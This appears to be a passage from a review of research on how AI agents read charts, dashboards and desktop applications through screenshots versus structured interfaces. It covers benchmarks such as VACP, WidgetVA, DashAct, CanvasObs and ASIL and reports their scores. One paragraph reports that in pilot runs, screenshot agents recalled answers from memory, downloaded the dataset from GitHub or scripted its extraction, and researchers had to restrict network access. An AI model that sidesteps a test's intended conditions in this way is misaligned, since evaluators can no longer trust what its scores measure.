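| Tools | All questions | Largest, smallest or median value | Comparing two values | Shape and crossing of lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 83.5% | 83.9% | 73.8% |
| Interaction | 78.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| Introspection | 80.2% | 88.5% | 85.6% | 75.7% |
| Both | 80.6% | 88.6% | 85.1% | 80.5% |

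The largest gain was 6.7 points, on questions such as whether two lines cross, and nearly all of it came from interaction alone. This makes sense, because a crossing is easier to see when enlarged than to work out from two lists of coordinates. But this figure covers only well-redrawn charts, which may have differed between conditions because the agent redrew the charts for each one. On all line charts, including the badly redrawn ones, the gain was 2.8 points.

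With the tools, the smallest of four Qwen models, Qwen3-VL-30B, fell from 94.8% to 87.0%, and its redrawn charts became much less accurate. It uses about 3 billion of its parameters at a time. Lu and colleagues conclude that models with roughly 20 billion or more active parameters benefit consistently. But in their results, Qwen3-VL-32B, which uses all 32 billion, fell from 95.6% to 93.3%. The two strongest Qwen models gained less than one point each.

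The smallest Qwen model scored far higher without any tools than Claude Haiku 4.5 did with all of them. The researchers ran the two families through different software and advise against comparing them, so the gains within each model are more informative than the absolute scores.

A small user study was closer to how people would use IVG. Twelve researchers explored a dataset of 3.86 million New York taxi rides with two agents, one with IVG and one that saw only pictures of its charts. Here the agents drew their charts from real data, so introspection returned true values. Eleven researchers preferred the agent with IVG. They gave their preferred agent an average of 4.5 out of 5 for citing correct numbers but didn't rate the other, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

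### Other tables that models extract for themselves

A table that a model extracts from a picture can help even though it contains no new information. In *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations*, Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2025) had three small open models convert charts into tables, then gave only the tables to a text-only language model. Accuracy rose by 15.4 to 19.6 points on misleading charts, such as those with an upside-down axis or one that starts well above zero. On ordinary charts it fell by up to 8.5 points, because the extraction introduced errors.

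The table helped because it removed the misleading shape. Models that received the table alongside the original picture showed no similar gain, and Tonglet and colleagues conclude that the models kept relying on the picture. For an agent facing a deceptive chart, it may therefore be better to replace the picture with a table than to provide both.

Das, Tarun and Mueller (2025), in *Charts-of-Thought*, also worked without the charts' underlying data. They prompted models to write a chart's values in a table, sort them and check them against the picture before answering. They tried this on 53 questions from a standard chart-reading test, with new data in the charts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 44.3 to 50.3 correct answers, and GPT-4.5's from 34.7 to 42.0. Removing the instruction to make a table lowered accuracy by 18%. Because every number still came from the picture, the improvement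 reflects more careful reading and more orderly reasoning, and doesn't show what a structured interface would add.

### Why the cost of pixels varies so much

The largest estimate of the gain from supplying the data comes from GPT-4, one of the weakest chart readers. Das and colleagues cite an experiment by Alexander Bendeck and John Stasko in which GPT-4 answered 87% of questions about bar and line charts correctly with the underlying data and 31% without it. On the same questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 70% from the pictures alone, using the extraction prompt, so the data could add at most 30 points. As models get better at reading charts, the data can improve accuracy less, although the difference in precision and price can remain.

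The results also depend on the questions. In *Format Matters*, Ho, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked twelve open models whether data supported a given claim, showing the same data as either a table or a chart. They used two sets of claims and scored the answers from 0 to 100 with F1, which penalizes both missed and false answers. Three of the models scored as follows.

| Model | First set, table | First set, chart | Second set, table | Second set, chart |
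|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 86.3 | 68.5 | 92.1 | 90.1 |
| InternVL3-38B | 82.4 | 62.5 | 90.1 | 86.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0 | 58.3 | 83.3 | 87.0 |

The same model lost about 18 points in one set and 2 in the other, most likely because the researchers built the sets differently. In the first, the claims came from scientific papers that reported results in tables, which a program later turned into charts. Such a claim may depend on a difference in the last decimal place, which is clear in a table but barely visible in a bar. In the second, the charts came first, and annotators wrote claims while looking at both the chart and the table.

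The charts in the first set were still readable. On a sample of 50 claims, one student scored 94 with tables and another scored 96 with charts. Two people are too few to compare the formats fairly, but their scores suggest that most of the models' losses on charts were avoidable.

Models lose much less accuracy by reading an image instead of text when the image contains printed numbers. *Texts or Images?* (Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues, 2025) compared tables supplied as text with pictures of the same tables, and found that the better format depended on the model, the question and the size of the table. In *CaTS-Bench* (2025), a test of how well models describe data that change over time, models stated the highest, lowest and average values more accurately when the values were printed on the plot. Removing the plot made little difference when the prompt already contained the numbers as text.

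An SVG file gives exact positions but not values, so models should read it more accurately than a picture and less accurately than a table, though the evidence is limited. *Do LLMs Have Visualization Literacy?* (2025) mentions a pilot in which models interpreted SVG files more accurately than ordinary image files, but gives no scores. *Exploring the Capability of LLMs in Performing Low-Level Visual Analytic Tasks* (2024) tested a language model on SVG charts and found that results varied with the number of data points and with whether the chart had value labels.

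Misreading explains only part of the advantage of text over images. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) tested models on the same 500 math problems as text and as images. Every model did worse with the images, even though it could transcribe their words accurately. Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, found a similar effect with charts. They inserted a false value at the start of a model's reasoning and checked whether the model still reached the right answer. The correct value was printed on the chart, and they counted only questions that the model could otherwise answer from both the image and the data table. On average, ten open models recovered 69% of the time with the image and 79% with the table.

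Models varied widely around that average. Qwen3.5-9B recovered 57% of the time with the image and 96% with the table, while two other models did better with the image. Models that can read a printed number evidently don't always go back to check it, and an image seems to make most of them less likely to check.

For questions about patterns, models can do better with a plot than with the data alone. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet datasets of 20 to 120 points as shuffled lists of numbers, scatter plots, or both. When the points formed four or five clusters, a correct plot made GPT-4.1 at least 2.3 times as accurate as it was without one, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at least 1.7 times as accurate. Plots also helped both models find curved trends and outliers. Tartaglini and colleagues had similarly found that supplying correct coordinates lowered accuracy on questions about overall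 patterns.

Long series of measurements work especially poorly as text. *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (2026) tested four models on heartbeat recordings, given either as plots or as numbers, and all four did better with plots, by 1.5 to 7.6 points. It attributes the gap mainly to the length of the text. *KairosVL* (2026) reports that a plot of 5,400 by 1,800 pixels uses only about 1,500 tokens, whereas a few hours of readings at half-minute intervals take too many tokens to be practical as text. Models given the numbers also tended to copy out large parts of them, sometimes until they reached the answer length limit.

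The models had to read the numbers as text, so these results don't mean that a picture is a better source than a data file. In *Can Multimodal LLMs Perform Time Series Anomaly Detection?* (2025), GPT-4o's F1 score for finding single abnormal points in a series was 5.7 from the numbers and 2.6 from a plot. For longer abnormal stretches, it was 12.0 from the numbers and 29.9 from the plot. But an ordinary statistical program that processed the numbers directly scored 62 on single points. PlotGround's agent had the same advantage, since it could use code to open a spreadsheet and pick out one row from thousands.

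## Agents working in interactive charts and dashboards

A dashboard is a page of linked charts with controls such as sliders and filters, and it shows only a small part of its data at any moment. Suppose the composting chart had a slider for the year and a filter for the type of housing. An agent looking for the 2019 share for apartments in Northgate would have to set both controls before the right bar appeared. Besides misreading the bar, it could leave the slider on the wrong year, miss the filter when clicking, or forget one number while looking up the next.

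VACP, a protocol from Stähle and colleagues, lets an agent work without reading the screen or clicking. In their experiment, agents with screenshots and the DOM succeeded in 42% of runs, compared with 96% for agents with VACP alone. It is much harder to tell how much of that gap comes from reading pixels.

### One task through VACP

One of the test applications is a bubble chart of health figures for the world's countries, with a slider for the year. In one task, where the answer is Japan, an agent working by sight would have to drag the slider to the right pixel, find the right bubble among many overlapping ones, and hover over it to confirm the name. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved it using both VACP and screenshots.

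The agent started with a screenshot and the application's state, which VACP supplies as a graph. Each node is a component, such as a chart or slider, with a fixed identifier and an optional description of its purpose. An edge means that one component contains or affects another, such as when a selection in one chart filters a second chart. VACP stores current settings, such as the selected year, separately from the graph.

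The agent then changed the year. VACP keeps a list of currently valid actions, with the parameters each one takes and their permitted ranges. To use one, the agent sends the action's identifier and parameters to what Stähle and colleagues call the execution gateway. The gateway finds the matching function in the application, checks that the action is still valid and that the parameters are within range, runs it, and returns either a confirmation or an error message that explains the problem. By contrast, a mouse click that lands two pixels off may do nothing, and the agent has to notice that from the next screenshot.

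The year was now right, but Claude still needed the numbers. The state graph describes the chart's data but leaves out the records, because a large dataset would not fit in the text a model can take in at once. Claude therefore queried the data behind the chart. VACP passes such queries to the application, which selects the rows or computes the average itself, so the model does no arithmetic. The query returned Japan, and Claude hovered over Japan's bubble to check before answering.

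### The experiment

Stähle and colleagues built five applications and wrote three tasks for each, which asked agents to locate, identify or compare items. They ran GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro three times on every task under four conditions. In the first condition, agents had screenshots and the DOM, and acted through simulated mouse events and JavaScript. In the second, the researchers also placed VACP's state in a hidden element of the page. In the third, agents had only VACP, and in the fourth they had everything. The table shows the number of successful runs out of 27 for each application and condition.

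| Application | Screenshots and DOM | Same, plus VACP's state in the DOM | VACP only | VACP, screenshots and DOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global health (bubble chart) | 7 | 6 | 27 | 27 |
| Seattle weather (two linked charts) | 4 | 5 | 24 | 25 |
| Olympic athletes (scatter plot and table) | 27 | 25 | 27 | 26 |
| US flights (network on a map) | 4 | 3 | 27 | 27 |
| Car specifications (parallel coordinates) | 15 | 21 | 25 | 26 |
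| All, out of 135 | 57 (42%) | 60 (44%) | 130 (96%) | 131 (97%) |

Seven people, six of them experts in visualization or interface design, did the same fifteen tasks with the ordinary interface and completed 85.7% of them. Some of their failures came from ambiguous task wording, which the researchers corrected before testing the agents. The interface therefore gave people enough information to solve nearly all the tasks. People who hovered over marks to get exact values were more precise than those who estimated from the axes.

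### How much of the gap is visual

Stähle and colleagues interpret the result as a gap between visual and semantic agents, and conclude that current multimodal models are inadequate for analysis that needs precision. But the two groups differed in more than vision, since VACP's agents could query the data, operate controls by name, and read a description of how the charts were linked.

The results on the Olympic application suggest that access to the data matters a great deal. It is the only application with a data table on the page, which the agents could probably read as text, and all 27 runs with screenshots and the DOM succeeded. On the flights map and the weather charts, which the browser draws on a canvas, the same models succeeded in 8 of 54 runs. The result for the car chart was in between. That chart uses SVG, so the DOM holds the positions of its lines but no convenient table of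 values. The comparison isn't clean, because the tasks differ and the Olympic page has filters for sport, gender and keywords, which are easier to operate than a brush, where the user drags a box across part of a chart.

This also helps explain why adding VACP's state to the DOM had so little effect. The state describes the application but leaves out the records, so these agents got no new numbers. It also gave them no new way to act, and they had to find the hidden element before they could use it.

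Stähle and colleagues report that agents working from screenshots and the DOM had trouble reading values, and also missed what the charts represented, struggled to get at data hidden in the DOM, and could not operate the charts precisely enough. Some agents improvised workarounds. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 could not brush an axis reliably, it worked out from the SVG shapes which lines belonged to the selection, then edited the page to recolor them as a check. Gemini 3 Pro estimated weather patterns by counting pixels of each color. An agent that has to improvise like this can fail before the right value is in view, and better controls might have been enough to prevent that. But none of the four conditions offered VACP's named actions without its data queries, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of better controls.

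Data queries also change what some tasks measure. One application draws regression lines through its scatter plot. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given only VACP, noted the risk of misreading the picture and computed the slopes from the data instead. This is a sensible way to get the answer, but it means the comparison is largely between reading a chart and querying a database, much like PlotGround's comparison of figures with source tables.

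In pilot runs, the screenshot agents recalled answers from well-known datasets, downloaded the data from GitHub, or wrote Python scripts to extract it from the page. Stähle and colleagues restricted network access and tightened the instructions to stop this, because they were testing the interface. An agent at work would normally be free to look for the data file, so 42% is probably lower than the same models would achieve in practice.

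The paper is inconsistent about whether screenshots help an agent that already has VACP. Stähle and colleagues report in the results that screenshots raise cost and time, typically without a matching rise in success, but they write in the limitations that visual context improves performance. Screenshots made no measurable difference to success on these tasks, with 130 successes without them and 131 with them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained four, three of them on a single weather task that it had failed every time without screenshots, while GPT-5.2 lost one and Gemini 3 Pro lost two. The Claude result suggests that the three runs of a task tend to succeed or fail together, so the 135 runs provide less evidence than 135 independent runs would.

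When agents had every interface available, about 65% of their steps used data or named actions and 29% used raw pixels or coordinates, often to check an answer they already had. In one run, an agent found the top country with a query and then opened its tooltip to resolve a rounding discrepancy. Such checks might matter more on messier data, where a query can return a precise value that doesn't answer the question. For instance, GPT-5.2 failed one task without screenshots because it assumed that "outlier" meant a particular statistical rule and so missed a point.

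All fifteen tasks are deliberately elementary. Stähle and colleagues reasonably argue that an agent that fails on them isn't ready for real analysis, but success on them is only weak evidence that an agent can do open-ended work. One of their participants remarked that real tasks are more complex. The same team designed the protocol, built the applications and chose the tasks, so the applications suit the protocol unusually well. Independent use has barely begun. The charting library Semiotic has an experimental bridge to VACP, built against version 0.1.0 when VACP's packages were not yet public.

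### Widgets with a common contract

*WidgetVABench*, a larger test from September 2026, includes harder questions and newer models. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WidgetVA*, present it together with a framework that resembles VACP. The basic unit is the widget, meaning one interactive chart, and every widget offers an agent the same three things:

W = (S, A, P)

S is the widget's state, which includes the data in view, the field each axis or color represents, any filters or sorting, the zoom range, the current selection, and feedback such as an open tooltip. A is the set of actions, such as filtering, zooming or brushing, each with named parameters. P is the set of perception queries, which return information without changing anything, such as a list of the visible records, a summary of them, or a correlation. These operations keep the same form whichever library drew the chart, so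 an agent doesn't have to learn each application separately.

In a demonstration on a public page about Seattle's weather, a photographer wants misty days with little heavy rain for a shoot. The agent selects fog and drizzle in a bar chart, which filters a linked scatter plot to the matching days. After narrowing the candidates to September, it brushes each half of the month in turn. The second half has more fog but also much more rain, so the agent recommends September 1 to 15. It could not have answered from the opening view, which shows all the days at once.

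The benchmark has 516 tasks with one widget and 608 with between two and six. Some spell out both the goal and the steps. Others leave one or both open, down to an instruction to explore a wind-farm dashboard and identify something worth investigating. Chen and colleagues score the answer, the similarity of the agent's steps to a reference sequence, and the state in which it leaves the charts. They compare four levels of support:

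- With no tools, the model sees the opening view and has to answer from it.
- With direct tools, it can call the widget operations from a flat list.
- With widget abstraction, it has the same operations, organized into state, actions and perception queries.
- With workflows, it also gets a library of 76 common analysis procedures, such as how to rank items under a constraint.

The table gives average answer scores out of 100. Two people did a tenth of the tasks.

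| Support | GPT-5.6 Luna, one widget | Gemini 3.6 Flash, one widget | Qwen3-VL-30B, one widget | GPT-5.6 Luna, several | Gemini 3.6 Flash, several | Qwen3-VL-30B, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 45.0 | 45.7 | 26.0 | 47.0 | 39.2 | 30.0 |
| Direct tools | 61.4 | 49.9 | 30.9 | 51.0 | 37.6 | 30.0 |
| Widget abstraction | 67.7 | 55.6 | 30.2 | 58.1 | 43.0 | 35.0 |
| Abstraction and workflows | 72.6 | 58.7 | 36.8 | 60.7 | 44.2 | 36.8 |
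| People | 74.8 | 74.8 | 74.8 | 57.1 | 57.1 | 57.1 |

From the first row to the last, the gains range from 5 to 28 points, far less than the 54 points between screenshots and VACP, though the two comparisons have different starting points. None of the four conditions has an agent using a mouse on the charts, so the experiment compares amounts of structured support and can't show what a structured interface adds over clicking. The no-tools scores are also surprisingly high. On tasks that involved several widgets and spelled out the goal and steps, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 67.8 from the opening view alone. Chen and colleagues tried to exclude datasets whose typical questions a single view could answer, but evidently many tasks still let a model answer, or guess, without interacting with the charts.

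The most informative comparison is between direct tools and widget abstraction, because agents can perform the same operations with both. With several widgets, direct tools hardly helped, and Gemini's score dropped slightly. Organizing the tools through widget abstraction raised answer scores by 5.8 points on average across the three models, and raised the score for leaving the charts in a suitable state by 23.1 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that a long flat list makes it hard to choose an operation and to see how an action in one chart has changed another. If so, an API with the right commands may still be hard for an agent to use if it doesn't describe the current state clearly.

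GPT-5.6 Luna's small lead over people on several-widget tasks should be interpreted cautiously. The two participants outscored the model when the goal was clear but the steps were not (91.7 against 81.6). They scored only 26 and 34 on the two types of open-goal task, where the grade depends on agreement with findings that earlier annotators recorded. Careful analysts can notice different things in the same dashboard, so low scores on those tasks do not necessarily mean poor analysis.

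### Errors that survive the better interface

Even with widgets and workflows, agents sometimes carried out a task mostly correctly but gave the wrong answer. Chen and colleagues count cases where the steps and the final state scored at least 60% but the answer scored below 50%. These made up 3.8% of GPT-5.6 Luna's runs, 13.5% of Gemini 3.6 Flash's and 16.8% of Qwen's. In one, GPT-5.6 Luna filtered the requested categories, sorted the bars, highlighted the leaders and compared the groups, but answered "West" instead of "East".

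Chen and colleagues list chart perception among the errors that persist, and this looks like an example, but we can't tell from the scores whether the agent misread a bar or made a reasoning error. Either way, it could have used a perception query to get the exact values. About 41% of GPT-5.6 Luna's successful calls were such queries, so it was able to use them. Access to exact values did not guarantee that the model would use them when they were needed, as in the tests where models did not use a number printed on the chart.

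Some agents failed earlier by filtering by category when the task required brushing a region of prices and revenues, so they answered from the wrong set of points. In another run, Qwen brushed the right region but then requested the same summary thirteen times, until it ran out of turns. It answered "Male" to a question that required comparing 36 men with 8 women. The number it needed was in every summary or available with one more query, so better vision would not have prevented this failure.

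### Real dashboards through screenshots

Most published dashboards offer an agent nothing like VACP or WidgetVA. *DASHBOARDQA* (Kartha, Masry and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 112 dashboards from Tableau Public, a site where people and organizations share interactive charts. The agents worked in a browser on a virtual computer and had at most 25 steps for each of the 292 tasks. Numerical answers counted as correct if they were off by no more than 5%. Some agents saw only screenshots, and others also received the accessibility tree, a text description of the elements on screen intended mainly for screen readers.

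| Agent | Screenshots | Screenshots and accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.9% | 38.7% |
| GPT-4o | 11.5% | 22.9% |
| OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 22.7% | 18.5% |
| GPT-4o with Jedi-7B | 33.1% | not tested |

The tree more than tripled Gemini 2.5 Pro's score and doubled GPT-4o's. GPT-4o improved even more without any text when it planned the steps and Jedi-7B, a small model trained to locate described elements on the screen, found where to click. Its accuracy rose from 11.5% to 33.1% (last row). Much of the original trouble was therefore in clicking the right spot on menus and tabs, not in reading charts from pixels. OpenAI's agent, built to work from screenshots, had less trouble locating where to click, and its score fell when it received the tree.

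Even with better aiming, two thirds of the answers were wrong. Agents often lost track of their plans. One had all the facts it needed by step 9 but repeated earlier actions until it reached the step limit. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached that limit on 77 tasks. Other agents misremembered a year from an earlier step or took a screenshot before the dashboard had finished updating. Kartha and colleagues also found that agents misread charts, in one case by confusing the lines in a multi-line chart. Their count of error types can't be used to estimate how common each cause is, because it covers only 58 tasks for the agent with Jedi, which failed on roughly 195.

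VizAgentBench (2026) tests agents on dashboards with several coordinated views and lets them send commands instead of clicks. According to Chen and colleagues, this command interface separates perception from action, so an agent still has to look at the charts but can't fail by missing a button. Such a test could isolate value reading in a live dashboard much better than a score for whole tasks.

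### Newer models and smaller targets

*DashAct* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) still includes clicking in the task but measures it separately. The team, a different one from PlotGround's, collected 348 questions about 142 real dashboards, mostly from Tableau Public. They recorded how a person would answer each question and used the key interactions as milestones. Agents saw only screenshots and had up to 20 turns. In a separate test, the researchers described a target in words and asked the model to point to it.

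| Model | Milestones reached | Correct answers | Controls hit when described | Chart marks hit when described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.9% | 51.7% | 90.3% | 64.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.1% | 47.7% | 94.4% | 53.4% |
| OpAgent-32B (open) | 37.8% | 33.0% | 88.5% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5 | 17.8% | 14.1% | 4.8% | 2.3% |

Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 answered about half the questions from screenshots alone, well above any result Kartha and colleagues reported, although the questions differ. GPT-5's scores are so low that it probably had trouble giving coordinates at all. It pointed to the correct chart or panel 62% of the time but hit the target inside it in only 13% of those cases.

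The better models can click buttons and menus almost reliably, but they are worse at hitting bars and dots. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for target size. This matters for reading values because hovering over a mark is often the only way to get its exact number, and an agent that can't land on the mark has to estimate from the axis. Zhang and colleagues add that ordinary controls often appear in the DOM or the accessibility tree as named elements, whereas marks may not appear at all. An agent is therefore also less likely to find a text alternative for the marks it struggles to hit.

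In some runs, however, Gemini 3 Flash hovered close to the intended mark, detected from the tooltip that it had the wrong one, and adjusted until it reached the right one. Printed figures don't provide this kind of feedback. Agents that didn't use the tooltip to correct themselves repeated the same inaccurate movement.

Zhang and colleagues also retested agents on the milestones they had missed, giving them progressively more help. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 27% of its misses when it received the correct history and the dashboard in the correct state. It could locate the target in another 38% when the researchers described it in words, and in 17% more when they highlighted or isolated the right part of the dashboard. It still failed on the remaining 18%. So in about two thirds of the cases, the model could find the target but had either reached the wrong state or not identified what to click.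 OpAgent-32B, for example, kept searching the screen for a filter inside a closed panel. It could find the button that opened the panel when the researchers named it, and it could use the filter once the panel was open, but it did not open the panel on its own. An action list like VACP's would address this directly, as long as the developer had included the panel's contents.

Reaching the milestones did not guarantee a correct answer either. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, to plan and aim better on dashboards. On 35 test tasks, the share of milestones it reached rose from 14.0% to 51.2%, but its correct answers rose only from two to three. Some runs by other models reached every milestone and still ended in a wrong answer, especially when the question combined values from different states of the dashboard, where the agent can no longer see the first value once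 the second is on screen.

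## Agents working in drawing canvases, desktop software and websites

An agent that edits a drawing or fills in a web form has to know which object to change, even if it doesn't have to read any numbers off the screen. That can depend on application state, which is everything a program keeps in memory about its documents and settings, whether or not it appears on screen. Structured interfaces should help most on these tasks, because sharper vision can't recover a fact that the program never drew. They often help a great deal, but part of the benefit in published tests comes from easier actions, and some structured interfaces do worse than an ordinary browser.

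### Three identical notes

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that edit an infinite canvas in *CanvasObs*. This kind of canvas is a drawing program's surface that the user can pan and zoom without reaching an edge, not the canvas element of a web page. In their example, a research team is assembling a report from notes, charts and study materials scattered across the canvas. The user asks the agent to move the editable copy of one note into the report. Three copies with the same text and appearance lie in an archive outside the visible area, and only the middle one is editable.

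The baseline agent comes from a starter kit for tldraw, a drawing program. It receives a screenshot and a list of nearby shapes with their identifiers, text and positions. For the archive, it gets only the outline of a cluster of unnamed objects. CanvasObs adds four kinds of information about the page in a text description.

| Kind of information | What the agent learns | For the three notes |
|---|---|---|
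| Identity and state | A permanent identifier for each object, with its text, style and layer, and whether it is locked or hidden | There are three separate notes, and the middle one is editable |
| Visibility and structure | Whether an object is visible, partly visible, covered or off screen, and which frame or group it belongs to | All three are off screen |
| Relations | Which arrows the program has attached to which objects, listed separately from guesses based on overlap or closeness | Not needed |
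| Off-screen positions | Where each unseen object is, in the coordinates that editing commands use | Where the middle note is now |

Three other tasks depend on different facts. In one, the agent has to move the blue chart from a stack of overlapping drafts, but the screenshot shows only the top draft. In another, four cards sit under the heading "Study setup A", but the program records only two as belonging to that frame, and the agent has to move the other two. In the last, two arrows seem to link a finding to its evidence, but the program has attached only one, and the other just touches the shapes.

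### Choosing the object and placing it

Xu and colleagues made ten versions of these tasks by changing only the hidden fact, such as which of the three notes was editable. Positions, labels and instructions stayed the same, so a rule such as "take the middle note" could not work in every version. They ran each of three models on each version 20 times with CanvasObs and 20 times without it, for 1,200 trials in 600 matched pairs.

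In the table, "right object" means the agent moved all the intended objects and no other candidates. Full success also required it to put them in the right place and leave everything else intact.

| Model | Right object, baseline | Right object, CanvasObs | Full success, baseline | Full success, CanvasObs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.5% | 94.5% | 9.5% | 49.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 36.5% | 3.5% | 24.0% |
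| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.5% | 14.0% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| All three | 16.5% | 48.3% | 4.3% | 25.0% |

The tasks are designed so that the baseline agent lacks the deciding fact. The gain therefore shows that a model can use such a fact when it has one, but it doesn't measure how often everyday editing depends on one.

Only Sonnet 4.5 clearly made good use of the description. By a rough calculation, an agent picking at random among the plausible candidates would move the right ones in up to 40% of trials. Even with CanvasObs, GPT-5.4 scored slightly below 40% and GPT-5.4-mini far below it, so both must often have done something other than pick one candidate, such as moving nothing. The researchers had switched off optional reasoning, and the two GPT models typically finished a trial in about two seconds, compared with 14 for Sonnet. The GPT models might do better with time to work through the description,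 which is about 77 kilobytes of text per request.

With CanvasObs, agents moved the right objects in 290 trials but placed them correctly in only 153 of those. Correct placement meant keeping the objects' size, avoiding overlaps and staying at least 8 units inside the destination's edges. A person dragging a note would do most of this by eye, but the agent has to work out coordinates. Xu and colleagues suggest commands for relative placement, such as "inside this box", and checks after each action.

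The experiment does not show which part of CanvasObs helped the agent, because the researchers tested all four kinds of information together, along with instructions for reading them. They also did not test giving the agent tldraw's own document, which would contain most of the same facts in a less convenient form.

### Many states behind one screen

Hidden state is just as common in office software. A spreadsheet cell that shows 62.4 might contain the number 62.4, the number 62.37 rounded for display, or a formula that averages a column on another sheet. If the task is to copy the exact value, or to make the cell update when the survey data change, the right action depends on what the cell contains.

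Xie and Chen (2026), in *ASIL*, put this argument in mathematical form. Let s be the complete state of the program and Pix(s) the picture it puts on the screen. Many different states can share one picture:

Pix(s₁) = Pix(s₂), although s₁ ≠ s₂

If two states of an application look the same on screen, an agent that decides from the current picture alone will behave the same way in both. When the states call for different actions, it can't be reliably right in both. The agent may be able to tell them apart by exploring, for example by clicking a spreadsheet cell and reading the formula bar, but that takes extra steps, and it first has to suspect that something is hidden.

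ASIL, short for Agent-Software Interaction Layer, replaces both the screenshot and the mouse. The agent receives a structured observation in JSON text that lists the active document, the editable elements with their values and data types, and background settings that a screenshot would usually leave out. The agent responds with a semantic action, which names an operation, a target and parameters, such as setting a particular cell to a given value.

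Each program has its own adapter that translates between it and this format. The adapter for LibreOffice Calc, a spreadsheet program, unpacks the saved file, gives each cell an identifier such as Sheet1!A1, lists its formula and writes changes back to the file. The adapter for Blender, a 3D graphics program, generates Python scripts that run inside Blender. The adapter for Gitea, a code-hosting site, calls the site's API.

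In one task, GPT-5.4 had to fill in a payroll spreadsheet. Working from screenshots, it tried to paste a table, identified that the tabs between columns were not working as intended, and tried variations until it had used up 15 actions. Through ASIL, it wrote the whole table in one action and passed all six checks. GPT-5.4 had identified the problem from the screen but could not enter the data, so the failure had little to do with hidden state or misread pixels.

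### What the ASIL scores compare

Xie and Chen tested agents on 380 tasks in 15 programs, and 80 of the tasks required moving information between programs. Agents using ASIL could take up to 15 steps and needed fewer than five on average, while agents using screenshots could take up to 50.

| Tasks | GPT-5.4, ASIL | GPT-5.4, screenshots | Claude Sonnet 4.6, ASIL | Claude Sonnet 4.6, screenshots |
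|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative programs | 75.8 | 11.7 | 81.2 | 29.2 |
| Office and diagrams | 85.0 | 1.2 | 74.3 | 7.5 |
| Developer tools | 91.7 | 6.7 | 89.8 | 51.7 |
| Files and email | 92.5 | 12.5 | 94.4 | 72.5 |
| Several programs | 73.8 | 1.2 | 75.1 | 0.0 |
| All | 81.6 | 6.6 | 81.2 | 26.6 |

Even Qwen3.5-2B, a very small open model, scored 58.0 through ASIL without special training. However, several features of the test make the gaps hard to interpret.

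Agents using ASIL received hints about the success criteria, taken from the grading program, but agents using screenshots did not. On 30 tasks, GPT-5.4 passed 29 through ASIL with the hints and 26 without them. The hints therefore explain only a small part of the 75-point gap between ASIL and screenshots, although they might have helped the screenshot agents more.

The step limits also differed, in the screenshot agents' favor. Equal limits would have been unfair because one ASIL action can replace dozens of clicks. Sonnet 4.6's screenshot score drops to 17.9 if only its first 15 actions count. But 50 steps may still be too few for a long task across several programs. Xie and Chen point out that agents often use nearly 100 steps on OSWorld, a widely used test of desktop tasks.

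Sonnet 4.6's two overall scores don't seem to measure the same thing. Its ASIL score of 81.2% doesn't match any whole number of passes out of 380, so it probably includes partial credit, while its screenshot score counts only complete passes. With partial credit, the screenshot score is 30.3, which narrows the gap by about four points.

Task difficulty matters more. On 60 easier tasks in single programs, which Xie and Chen consider roughly comparable to OSWorld, Sonnet 4.6 passed 53.3% from screenshots, so even a perfect score would put ASIL no more than 47 points ahead.

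GPT-5.4 passed only 15.0% of those easier tasks from screenshots, which is suspiciously low. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of agent research, reports that OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent had already reached 38.1% on OSWorld in its research preview. The two sets of tasks are only roughly comparable, but a much newer model from the same company should not do so much worse. GPT-5.4 may have worked poorly with this particular screenshot setup, much as GPT-5 did on dashboards, so Sonnet 4.6's result is the better guide to what models can do from screenshots.

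Another concern is that the grading program reads each application's state through the same adapter that ASIL agents use, so if the adapter misread a file, the agent and the grader would share the error. Xie and Chen checked this with a separate program that read the raw files, and its output matched the official grades on all 60 results they compared.

### Access is only part of a good interface

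More revealing comparisons are between ASIL and other structured interfaces, with the same tasks, models and step limits and no hints. LibreOffice's own automation interface, UNO, lets scripts control almost everything in the program. On 60 LibreOffice tasks, ASIL beat UNO by 28 to 38 points, depending on the model. Both let the agent inspect and change a document without a screen, so hidden state can't explain the difference. Xie and Chen attribute it to ASIL's consistent observations and restricted set of actions, which are easier to use than UNO's long list of low-level commands. Chen and colleagues had similarly found that organizing the available operations for chart widgets helped more than adding them as a flat list.

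Another test supports this explanation. Xie and Chen changed how ASIL reached LibreOffice documents, either by editing the files directly or by running a script, and kept the agent's observations and actions the same. GPT-5.4 scored 98.6 with both methods.

ASIL had no such advantage in draw.io, a diagram editor that already has an MCP-based interface for agents. On 20 tasks, ASIL matched that interface with GPT-5.4 and scored lower with Sonnet 4.6. The sample is small, with each task worth five points, but the result suggests that a general-purpose layer adds little where a program already has a good interface.

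On 44 tasks in GIMP, an image editor, agents scored 44.1 with ASIL alone and 43.7 when they also received a screenshot at every step, even though photographs don't reduce easily to a list of elements. On 24 harder photo-editing tasks through ASIL, GPT-5.4 averaged 14.7 and completed none. Xie and Chen think the available actions were the limitation. An agent that can see a badly lit face still needs a command to select it. The GIMP result therefore shows only that screenshots didn't help with the commands available, not that they are useless for editing images.

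### Websites and their APIs

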